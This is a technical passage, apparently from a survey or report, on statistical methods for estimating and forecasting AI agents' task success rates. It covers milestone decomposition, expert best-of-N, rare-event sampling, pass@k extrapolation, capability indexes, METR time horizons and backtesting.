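If the agent never reaches one of the milestones, the product is zero and the tester still has no useful estimate. Phuong and colleagues proposed expert best-of-N for this case. Each time the agent has to act, the model generates N possible continuations, and a program sorts them by the probability the model gives them, highest first. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first one that would make progress. The further down the expert has to go, the more help the agent is assumed to have received.

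The method measures this help in bits. Choosing the i-th continuation costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, and b bits correspond to a probability of 2⁻ᵇ. Each choice therefore multiplies the estimated success rate by 1 ÷ (i(i + 1)):

| Continuation chosen | Cost in bits | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1/2 |
| Second | 2.58 | 1/6 |
| Third | 3.58 | 1/12 |
| Fourth | 4.32 | 1/20 |

If the expert picks the first, first and third continuations in a three-step task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or about 2%. The factors for all possible positions add up to 1, so they can serve as a probability distribution over the expert's choice.

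But that distribution is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on how hard the step is. Taking the first continuation on the list halves the estimate, even when every continuation would work. An agent that never makes a mistake on a ten-step task would get an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) shows that no other conversion from bits to probability would fix this. Each trivial step added to the end of an easy task, such as printing "hello world", adds at least one bit but leaves the success rate almost unchanged. With enough of these steps, the easy task has as many bits as a very hard one, and no formula can convert the same number of bits into two different success rates.

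### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues also compared both methods with full runs. They chose ten tasks with two to eight milestones each, in which every subtask depends on the result of the one before. The agents used GPT-4o or, for easier tasks, GPT-3.5. The researchers ran each task 100 times in full and took 100 samples per milestone, starting the later milestones from the agent's own successful runs. They ran expert best-of-N only three times per task, with 16 continuations at each step.

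The team graded the full runs in two ways. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right value for every milestone, in order. Under the other rule, only the final answer counted. Half of the tasks are shown here:

| Task | Milestone estimate | Full runs, strict rule | Full runs, final answer only | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and rerun a program | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
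| Debug a program | 36.4% | 30% | 40% | 5.0% |
| Follow clues through files | 39.2% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Calculate gas volumes | 55.6% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 95.2% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

The milestone method did well under the strict rule. The rate from full runs fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on only one task, the first in the table. That miss is weak evidence against the method, because the 1% rate comes from one success in 100 runs. An agent with a true rate of 0.3%, the top of the interval, would succeed at least once in 100 runs about a quarter of the time.

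When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten observed rates were above the milestone method's intervals. Two of these misses were small enough that they could be noise in the full runs (76% against an upper limit of 75.3%, and 25% against 23.2%). But the estimate was below the observed rate on all ten tasks, so the method fairly clearly underestimates these rates.

The bias arises because agents can reach the right answer without following the prescribed route. In the file task, 79% of runs ended with the right answer, but only 46% also had every intermediate value right and in order. The milestone method estimates the second figure. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks that suited the method and expect the bias to be worse on realistic ones. For example, a programmer debugging a large codebase can often fix the bugs in any order, and a fixed sequence of milestones excludes most valid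 orders.

Expert best-of-N was much worse. It estimated a 0.4% success rate for the doubling task, which the agent almost always completed. That is about the rate that eight first choices in a row would give. Its estimates had little relation to the actual success rates, even though the team left failed runs out of the average, which should have raised the estimates.

The milestone method therefore reduces variance but adds bias, and whether this helps depends on the success rate. Suppose the bug-fixing agent from the earlier example can also succeed by guessing the cause without reproducing the bug, and its true rate is 0.3% instead of 0.2%. The milestone estimate will settle at 0.2% no matter how many samples the tester takes. But 100 full runs would still show no success 74% of the time, and an estimate that is a third too low is a much better starting value than none. If the true rate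 were 60% and the prescribed route accounted for 40%, then 100 full runs would usually give an estimate within ten percentage points of the truth, while the milestone estimate would be twenty points too low. Nine of the ten test tasks had success rates of 20% or more, so the test provides good evidence about the bias but very little about how the method performs at the low success rates where testers need it.

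### Rare-event sampling

Engineers faced the same problem long before AI researchers did, for example when estimating how often a structure will fail. Their standard method, subset simulation, also multiplies conditional probabilities, but it uses rising thresholds on a continuous score instead of hand-written milestones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar method, adaptive multilevel splitting. It chooses each threshold from the scores so far, discards the samples below it, and makes varied copies of the rest.

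If about 10% of the samples pass each threshold, an event with a probability of one in a million takes six levels. With 1,000 samples per level, that is about 6,000 samples, whereas direct sampling needs a million to see the event once. *SCARCE* (2026) notes that, for an event with probability P, the number of samples needed generally grows with the logarithm of 1/P instead of with 1/P.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied subset simulation to models accessible only through prompts and responses, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often artificially generated prompts lead to extremely long answers. These estimates hold only for those artificial prompts.

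A tester could use an agent's progress score as the continuous score. If the grader gives full credit to any valid solution, a run that succeeds by an unexpected route would also pass every lower threshold and so count as a success. This would remove the main cause of the milestone method's bias.

Højmark and colleagues recommended looking into another method from this family, weighted ensemble sampling, and two years later Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tried it on text generation. It works roughly as follows:

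1. Start 100 samples, each with a weight of 0.01.
2. At a checkpoint, sort them into groups by some measure of progress. Say 96 look unpromising and four look promising.
3. Continue with 50 samples from each group, copying the promising ones and dropping some of the others. Each group keeps its total weight, so the promising samples now weigh 0.04 ÷ 50 = 0.0008 each and the unpromising ones 0.96 ÷ 50 = 0.0192.
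4. Repeat at later checkpoints, then add up the weights of the samples that end in success.

If five promising samples succeed after a single checkpoint and no others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0008 = 0.4%. Successes from the unpromising group also count, with their larger weight, so the method is unbiased whatever measure of progress the tester uses.

A bad measure can still make the method useless in practice. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a small model had to continue a children's story, and the target was a type of continuation that occurs about once in 80,000 samples. The best measure, which used the model's internal activations early in the text and a classifier's score later on, made the method about twice as efficient as direct sampling. The classifier's score alone made it less than half as efficient as direct sampling, because it is hard to predict how a story will end from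 its opening words. With random grouping, the method returned an estimate of zero about nine times in ten. Such estimates are correct on average only because the rare nonzero ones are far too high. A progress score that barely moves until late in a task could cause the same problem.

Importance sampling is a sound version of the idea behind expert best-of-N. It draws from a source that produces the rare event more often, then multiplies each result by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under that source. Expert best-of-N replaces this ratio with a fixed factor of at most one half. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a modified copy of the model as the source and calculated the actual ratio. For rare types of output, this method matched the estimates from direct sampling while using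 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The calculation requires the probability of every token under both models, and the product of the per-token ratios could become very unstable over a long agent run.

These methods are better founded than the two from 2024, but the experiments covered only single responses. To use splitting or weighted ensembles on agents, testers would also have to save and copy the entire working environment mid-run.

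### Extrapolating from repeated attempts

Giving the agent several attempts at each task is another way off the floor. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a task with success rate p and independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent that succeeds 1% of the time has a pass@100 of 63%. If a tester has made n attempts and c of them succeeded, the standard estimate for any k up to n is

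1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. This is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain a success. With one success in 16 attempts, the estimate of pass@8 is 50%, because half of all groups of eight include the successful attempt.

Estimating pass@k for k larger than n, the number of attempts per task, requires an assumption about how success rates vary between tasks. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time on every task has a pass@100 of about 63%. An agent that always succeeds on 1% of the tasks and never on the rest has the same average success rate, but its pass@100 is 1%.

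Many researchers have fitted a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic axes and extended it to larger k. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found that this works badly and sometimes predicts success rates above 100%. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and a pattern at small k may not continue at large k. They instead assume that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter curve between 0 and 1, and fit it to the counts of successes and failures. They also make each new attempt on the task with the fewest successes so far. Checked against 10,000 recorded attempts per problem on coding, mathematics and adversarial prompts, their method predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000 more accurately than the older methods.

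Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved that such forecasts always depend to some extent on the assumed curve. In general, n attempts per task determine pass@k only up to k = n, and adding more tasks doesn't help. They used recorded attempts by Llama 3 models to calculate the range of pass@1000 values consistent with 16 attempts per task. On one set of mathematics problems, the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6%, a factor of over 2,600, which puts pass@1000 between 92% and almost 100%. On competitive programming problems, the unsolved share varied by a factor of only 1.5, but pass@1000 could be anywhere from 23% to 50%. With 64 attempts per task, the ranges became very narrow in all four cases studied, although this ignores the noise from having a limited number of tasks.

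The beta distribution also failed badly in one of the four cases. On a set of 127 school mathematics problems, the model had a success rate above 20% on every problem but one, which it solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts. Almost all the failures at k = 1,000 came from that problem. The smooth fitted curve could not represent a single outlier, so it understated the remaining failure rate by a factor of at least 85.

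Pass@k also assumes that every attempt starts from scratch. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) models agents that may keep some of their progress after a failure. Suppose a task has three milestones, and an agent passes each with a probability of 20% per try and gets 15 tries in total. It finishes 60% of the time if it keeps its progress, but only 8% of the time if every failure sends it back to the start, so a success rate estimated under one rule can't be used as an estimate under the other.

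Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated across prompts instead of attempts. For each prompt, they calculated the probability of an unwanted response, which can be above zero even if no sampled response shows the behaviour. They then used the ten highest values in a small test to predict the highest value in a much larger one. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. A tenfold error may be acceptable in a safety warning, but it would leave a benchmark forecaster unsure whether a model's success rate was 0.1% or 1%.

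A fitted beta distribution gives a starting value for tasks that the agent has never solved. If its parameters are α and β, a task with no successes in n attempts gets an estimated success rate of α ÷ (α + β + n). This estimate is always above zero, even for a task the agent can't do at all. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) notes that the share of problems still unsolved after 32 attempts isn't enough to determine how many would never be solved. In Singh and Singh's programming data, 87 of 140 problems had no success in 10,000 attempts. For any one of them, the true rate could be zero or as high as about 0.03%.

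## Turning progress scores into a forecast for later models

A forecast for a later model starts with a good estimate of a current model's success rate. It also requires assumptions about how fast models improve and how much a gain in progress raises the success rate. Forecasters usually fit a line to the progress scores of successive releases, extend it to a future date, and convert the projected score into a success rate.

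### Building a comparable series

Every release in the series has to attempt the same tasks with the same scaffold and budget. Public results rarely meet this condition. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the records that forecasters use, found that testers changed their protocols over time, that new versions of benchmarks didn't always keep the old scale, and that many repeated observations came from a handful of sources. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety reported a large rise in the success rate on the Remote Labor Index, but the newest models also had stronger scaffolds, including a second agent that criticised the first one's work. A line through the old and new results would therefore combine the effects of better models and better scaffolds.

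Rerunning the older models solves this, if they are still available. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software, it re-estimated results for only 14 of 33 models. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have needed significant changes to the scaffold. Forecasters who expect to need a long series of scores should therefore save complete records of each run, so that they can apply a new scoring rule later without rerunning the models.

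Forecasts usually concern frontier models, meaning those that scored at least as well as every earlier model when they were released. Including weaker models would lower the trend line and make it describe the average model instead. But selecting record-holders also favors models that scored high by chance. If five equally good models each have a standard error of one step in their average progress, the best score among them will be about 1.2 steps too high on average. Rerunning the record-holder and using only the new runs removes this bias.

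### One-step and two-step forecasts

A straight line through percentages eventually goes above 100%. Forecasters avoid this by converting a share x to log-odds:

log-odds(x) = ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Log-odds are zero at 50% and have no upper or lower limit. A one-unit gain is a rise from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98.1%, so equal gains in log-odds add fewer percentage points near 100%.

With t for the release date and s for the success rate, a one-step forecast fits a single line:

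log-odds(s) = a + b·t

A two-step forecast goes through an intermediate measure z:

z = c + d·t
log-odds(s) = e + f·z

The forecaster estimates the constants a to f from past models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses both forms.

Substituting the first line of the two-step forecast into the second gives log-odds(s) = (e + fc) + fd·t, which is also a straight line in t. The intermediate measure z therefore doesn't change the shape of the forecast, but it lets the forecaster use more data. The line for z can include releases that never succeeded, whose log-odds of success are undefined. The line from z to s can include models behind the frontier, assuming that a given z corresponds to the same success rate for them as for frontier models.

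For task progress, a natural choice of z is the log-odds of p, the reliability per step. The product rule, s = pⁿ, can then replace the second line, with the rule applied to each task separately. If steps differ in difficulty, the forecaster can multiply each step's reliability instead.

If no model has succeeded, forecasters have no data to estimate e and f, so they have to assume a link between progress and success, such as the product rule. This is a serious weakness, because forecasters most want to use progress scores when the success rate is still zero.

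A capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks, can replace the date in the first line. This separates how fast models are improving in general from how much general improvement helps on the task. The forecaster then also has to predict the index.

### A hypothetical example

Suppose three releases, six months apart, complete an average of 4.0, 7.9 and 12.2 steps of a 20-step task. Under the product rule, these averages imply p = 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The log-odds of p are 1.39, 2.20 and 2.94, which lie almost exactly on a line that rises by 0.78 per release. Extending the line by six months gives log-odds of 3.73, or p ≈ 0.977, and a forecast success rate of about 62% on the full task.

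The forecast depends on which quantity the forecaster extends:

| Quantity extended in a straight line | Forecast success rate |
|---|---|
| p | None, since p would be 103% |
| Log-odds of p | 62% |
| Average progress | 66% |
| Log-odds of average progress | 64% |
| Log-odds of the success rate | 82% |

Extending average progress works for one more release, but for the release after that it predicts more than 20 completed steps on a 20-step task. The last row forecasts one release ahead from success rates of 1%, 12% and 36%. Their log-odds are −4.5, −2.0 and −0.6. The second gain is much smaller than the first, so a straight line through the log-odds overshoots. In practice, the first release would probably have no observed successes, and the forecaster would have only two usable points.

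The line's forecast for a model depends on when that model is released. If the next release came after three months instead of six, the forecast would be 50%.

Now suppose that every release passes the last step only 10% of the time. Average progress would be 3.9, 7.8 and 11.9 steps instead of 4.0, 7.9 and 12.2. With 46 runs per release, the standard error of the third average is about one step, so the forecaster couldn't use average progress to tell the two cases apart. But the forecast success rate for the next release would be about 6% instead of 62%.

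The success rates do differ, since the third release would succeed about 4% of the time instead of 36%, and 46 runs would show that difference clearly. A forecaster should therefore check whether the conversion from progress to success reproduces the success rates already observed. This check doesn't work early in a series because there is too little data on the last step. At p = 0.80, fewer than one run in 46 reaches that step, so the first release gives almost no information about it. Starting the agent at the last step, as in the milestone method, would provide some information.

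### How wide the forecast should be

With 46 runs per release, sampling noise alone gives the forecast a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 76%. This interval assumes that the trend is exactly straight and the product rule is exactly right. Most of the noise comes from the latest release, because its log-odds have a weight of 4/3 in the extrapolation, compared with 1/3 for the second release and −2/3 for the first. Extra runs are therefore most useful for the latest release.

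Resampling is a convenient way to include the uncertainty of both fits. In each round, the forecaster draws tasks at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, refits both lines and calculates a new forecast. A new model won't fall exactly on either line, so the forecaster should also add a random error to each line's prediction, about as large as the scatter of past models around that line. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives a range.

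Drawing individual runs instead of whole tasks makes the range too narrow, because a second run of the same task provides much less information than a run of a new one. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. If repeated runs were independent given a task's length and the model, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%.

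Resampling can't show that the conversion is wrong. In the example, if the forecaster had assumed equal steps throughout, no amount of resampling would lower the 62% forecast to 6%. Reporting a separate forecast for each plausible conversion is better than combining them into one interval, which hides how much they differ.

### Predicting from other benchmarks

Many published forecasts first estimate a model's ability from its final results on many tasks, using principal components, capability indexes, item response models or time horizons. These estimates don't account for how far an agent got through a task it failed.

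Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used principal components. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Principal component analysis then looks for weighted combinations of the scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component was close to an overall average and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Three components together accounted for about 97%. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on these components, the forecast for another benchmark is usually

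log-odds(s) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

Within each model family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute, so the components predicted results across families better than compute did.

To test whether this works for agents, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to chat models on two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They held out the top 10% of models on each, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The formula predicted the held-out scores accurately, although the models used for fitting scored more than ten points lower. It gave a large weight to HumanEval, a test of writing short programs.

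This evidence is encouraging but limited. Each benchmark had only one or two test models, and the team split the models by score instead of release date. The test also doesn't show whether partial progress helps forecast success, because Ruan and colleagues predicted AgentBoard's success rate from unrelated benchmarks instead of from the progress rate it publishes.

"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" also registered its formulas in May 2024, before the results it was predicting existed. The formulas covered several tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. By September, they had been tested on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and their predictions were accurate. Because these tasks have short answers, the result provides little evidence about agents that need to complete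 dozens of steps.

Predictions of the gains from prompting techniques were nearly as accurate using 12 well-chosen models as using all 47 in the training set. If the same holds for agents, forecasters could save a lot of money by not running an agent benchmark on every available model.

### Capability indexes

Principal components need scores for nearly every model on the same benchmarks, and those benchmarks eventually reach their ceilings. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, gets around this by linking benchmarks through the models they share. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method. In essence, it fits

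score = σ(αᵦ · (Cₘ − Dᵦ))

where Cₘ is the capability of model m, Dᵦ is the difficulty of benchmark b, αᵦ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ converts log-odds back into a share. If an old model and a new one have no benchmark in common, models that took both sets of tests still place them on the same scale.

Estimated capability has risen roughly linearly over time, even though the method uses no information about dates. This makes the index a convenient intermediate measure, but the slope can change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. Its central estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024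 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

In the hypothetical example, doubling the slope after the third release would raise the forecast from 62% to about 80%. A slope 1.3 times as steep would give 69%, and one 3 times as steep would give 90%. The uncertainty about the pace of progress is therefore about as large as the sampling noise from 46 runs, and a forecaster has to add it separately.

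A high index also doesn't guarantee success on a particular kind of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of its employees. The second line of a two-step forecast has to come from results on the tasks of interest, because the index only measures general ability.

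### Item response models

Item response models apply the same idea to individual tasks. They come from educational testing, where they estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. In the simplest version, the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, divide an agent's ability between its model and its scaffold:

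log-odds(s) = θ(model) + θ(scaffold) − β(task)

This lets them combine leaderboards that tested different pairings, as long as some models and scaffolds recur. They fitted the statistical model to public results on four coding benchmarks. They scored its predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 0.93 for new pairings of a known model and a known scaffold, compared with 0.85 for a simple rule that gave every agent the task's average success rate.

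Predictions for a new benchmark were much weaker. Ge and colleagues estimated each task's difficulty from its description, its tests and a reference solution. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of software bugs, the best version of their method scored 0.70, compared with 0.57 for the simple rule and 0.91 for a model fitted to the actual results.

A forecaster can't apply the method directly to a future model, because a model with no results has no estimated ability. One could instead fit a line to the abilities of past frontier models, extend it, and use the projected ability to predict success on each task. The scaffold term would remove some of the effect of changing scaffolds, but Ge and colleagues caution that separating model ability from scaffold effects may stop working as developers train models alongside their own scaffolds.

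The method also uses only passes and failures, and Ge and colleagues leave partial credit to future work. An extension for task progress could give each step k its own difficulty, δₖ, and set the log-odds of passing that step, once the earlier ones are complete, to θ − δₖ. In the hypothetical example, the hard last step would then improve along with the others, with its pass rate rising from 10% to about 20%, and the forecast would be 12% instead of 6%. This extension assumes that a bottleneck improves at the same rate as easier steps, which would need to be tested empirically.

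### METR's time horizon

A time horizon replaces abstract difficulty with the time a person needs for the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR normally runs each model six times on each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. It then fits a curve for each model, which in terms of the 50% horizon H and the task length L is

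log-odds(s) = β · (log₂H − log₂L)

Each doubling of H raises the log-odds by β.

Frontier horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so log₂H is close to a straight line in time. Extending that line gives a future H, which the formula converts into a success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80% imply that β is about 0.7. If the frontier horizon is four hours, the formula with this β gives a 33% success rate on eight-hour tasks, rising to 67% after the horizon doubles twice more.

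Success rates predicted from a time horizon are averages over many tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A forecast of 50% for one two-hour task could therefore be badly wrong in either direction, even if the horizon is accurate.

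Equal increases in the horizon also don't always represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in log₂L with a flexible curve shared by all models. Difficulty for AI barely changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rose again for longer tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than the straight line did, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two versions gave nearly the same results.

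The human times add another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in these times, including for tasks where METR estimated the time because no person succeeded. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3. With β at 0.7, that shift would change a 50% forecast to 30% or 70%. Some of this error would cancel if the same people also timed the task being forecast.

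The models that matter most to a forecast have become the hardest to measure. METR's methods page warned in May 2026 that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how quickly models approached this limit. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra forecast 24. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The central estimate suggested that Cotra's forecast was much too low, but METR had too few long tasks to establish by how much.

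METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

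Adding longer tasks lets a benchmark measure longer horizons, but the old trend may not mean the same thing over the new range. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no prior reason to expect difficulty to keep rising steadily with human completion time beyond about 30 hours, where the earlier tasks ended. The horizon could jump after a small gain in ability if difficulty rises slowly over some stretch of longer tasks, or stall while models continue to improve if difficulty rises steeply.

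### Why time horizons fail on freelance projects

Time horizons are useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety tested this on the Remote Labor Index, which covers work such as 3D design, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. The professionals who did the original projects had recorded how long each one took. When the Center grouped the projects by these times, the models' success rates didn't fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly.

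How difficult a task is for the models depends more on the kind of work than on how long it would take a person. Transcribing music can be quick for a skilled person but is still out of reach for the models, while they can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours. A set of projects that mixes these kinds of work therefore has difficult tasks at every length.

If success rates barely change with project length, β is close to zero. The curve may then never cross 50%, or it may cross at an implausible length that could change greatly if a few results were different. For example, a model that succeeds on 16% of projects regardless of length has no 50% horizon. Extending a horizon trend measured on software tasks to freelance work would therefore give a precise-looking forecast that the freelance results don't support.

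The Center continues to use the success rate as its main measure and says the relationship may change as models improve. Forecasters can still fit the success rate to release dates or a capability index. They could also estimate separate difficulties for music, animation, coding and other kinds of work, so that the forecast depends on the mix of projects instead of their length.

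## How the forecasts are tested against later results

All of these forecasts rely on assumptions that forecasters can check only against results from later models. They can publish a prediction and wait, but that often takes a year or more. A backtest is faster because they fit the method to earlier models and check it on later ones that already have results.

### What a fair backtest requires

Suppose a benchmark has results for eight releases. The forecaster sorts them by release date, fits the method to the first three and predicts the fourth, then fits it to the first four and predicts the fifth, and so on up to the eighth. This growing window produces five predictions that are each one release ahead. The same fits also produce four predictions two releases ahead and three predictions three releases ahead, which the forecaster can compare to see how quickly accuracy declines for later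 releases.

Later results can also leak into a forecast in less obvious ways. If the forecast uses principal components or a capability index, the forecaster has to recalculate them for each window from the scores available at the time, excluding the target benchmark. The forecaster also has to choose the progress score separately for each window, using only the earlier models.

Some hindsight is hard to avoid in a backtest. The test usually uses the actual release date of the model it predicts, which a real forecaster wouldn't have known. Rerunning old models with one modern scaffold makes their results comparable, but nobody could have run them that way at the time. Such a test can show whether a method works when the scaffold stays fixed, but it will probably make the method look more accurate than it would have been in practice.

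### Measuring the error

The usual measure for predicted success rates is the root-mean-square error:

RMSE = √( (1/N) · Σ (predicted − observed)² )

Errors of 2, 3 and 10 percentage points give an RMSE of 6.1 points, compared with a plain average of 5, because squaring gives large misses more weight. Even a perfect forecast has some error, since the observed rate is noisy. If a model's true success rate is 20%, a single pass through 46 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points.

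RMSE works badly when success rates are near zero. Suppose one forecaster predicts 0.1% and the model solves 2 of 46 tasks (4.3%), while another predicts 50% and the model solves 25 of 46 (54.3%). Both forecasts are wrong by just over 4 points. But if the tasks are independent and equally hard, the first result is about 280 times less likely under the forecast than under the best-fitting success rate, while the second is only slightly less likely. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual result, captures this difference.

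The log score is a proper score, meaning that forecasters get the best expected result by reporting what they really believe. So is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability and o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

which is lowest when p = q. The absolute error, |p − o|, lacks this property. A forecaster who believes an agent has a 70% chance of success would get the lowest expected absolute error by claiming 100%.

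Forecasts that give ranges should also be checked for coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated interval. An 80% interval should contain the result 80% of the time. Checking this requires many outcomes, because in a set of ten forecasts, even a well-calibrated method has about a 12% chance of missing four or more. The check should also consider the width of the intervals, since a wide enough interval will contain any result.

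Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. On five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of respondents' 80% intervals contained the result, averaging 81%. For AI company revenue, only 58% did. The benchmark forecasts look well calibrated, but respondents were all predicting the same five results, so a surprising result on one benchmark could have changed the average considerably.

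### Does a progress score add anything?

The most important test compares a forecast based on release dates and past success rates with one that also uses a progress score. Both should fit the same earlier releases and predict the same later ones. If adding the progress score clearly lowers the error, progress contains information about future success that past success rates do not.

When early releases have no successes, the simpler forecast produces no answer, and the progress score could win the comparison for that reason alone. A standard fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each release, which turns 0 out of 46 into about 1.1%. For a fair comparison, the progress score should also exclude any bonus for finishing.

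Forecasters can also test how much warning a progress score gives. They could choose a threshold, such as a 10% success rate, and find the first release at which each method correctly predicted when a later model would cross it. If the progress-based forecast first did this at release 3 and the simpler one at release 5, the progress score gave two releases' more warning. They would also have to count false alarms, because otherwise a method that always predicts an imminent breakthrough would appear to give the most warning.

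One benchmark can't show whether progress scores improve forecasts. If each comparison were a coin flip, a progress score that adds nothing would still produce the better forecast in all five predictions about 3% of the time. Errors in successive forecasts also tend to go in the same direction, which makes five out of five by chance more likely. A convincing test would need dozens of benchmarks with several comparable releases each.

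No published study appears to have compared these forecasts with later results across successive releases of AI agents. The closest analysis, in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), predicted whether individual runs would succeed. Its baseline used each model's overall benchmark score and simple features of the task, such as the number of actions in a reference solution. The researchers fitted the predictor to data from five models and tested it on the sixth, holding out each model in turn. Adding measures of ability from the models' own runs made the predictions worse, raising the Brier score from 0.204 to 0.220. Guessing the average success rate every time would have scored about 0.24.

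This is weak evidence against progress scores because the test included only six models, it ignored release order, and the added measures weren't strictly progress scores. Like EarlyEval, the method needed runs by the held-out model.

### A backtest of six methods

Pimpale and colleagues ran the most relevant backtest of forecasts for frontier models, although it did not include progress scores. They compared six methods, each of which starts from either a model's release date or its training compute. Two of the methods predict the benchmark score directly. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, then use it to predict the benchmark score. This measure is either the first principal component of other benchmark scores or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

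The data covered 38 models with downloadable weights and six benchmarks of instruction following, reasoning, mathematics, science and general knowledge. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then used the first two to predict the third, and the first three to predict the fourth. They recalculated the principal component each time, using only earlier data and leaving out the target benchmark.

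The first test was of how well each measure predicts a new model's benchmark score when the model's value on that measure is already known. With benchmark scores scaled so that 1 is perfect, the RMSE was 0.068 for the principal component, 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for release date. A model's results on other tests therefore predicted its score much better than its release date did.

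The full forecasts also had to predict the intermediate measure. Pimpale and colleagues calculated their errors for frontier models only:

| Intermediate measure | Error starting from release date | Error starting from compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Elo rating | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| First principal component | 0.082 | 0.105 |

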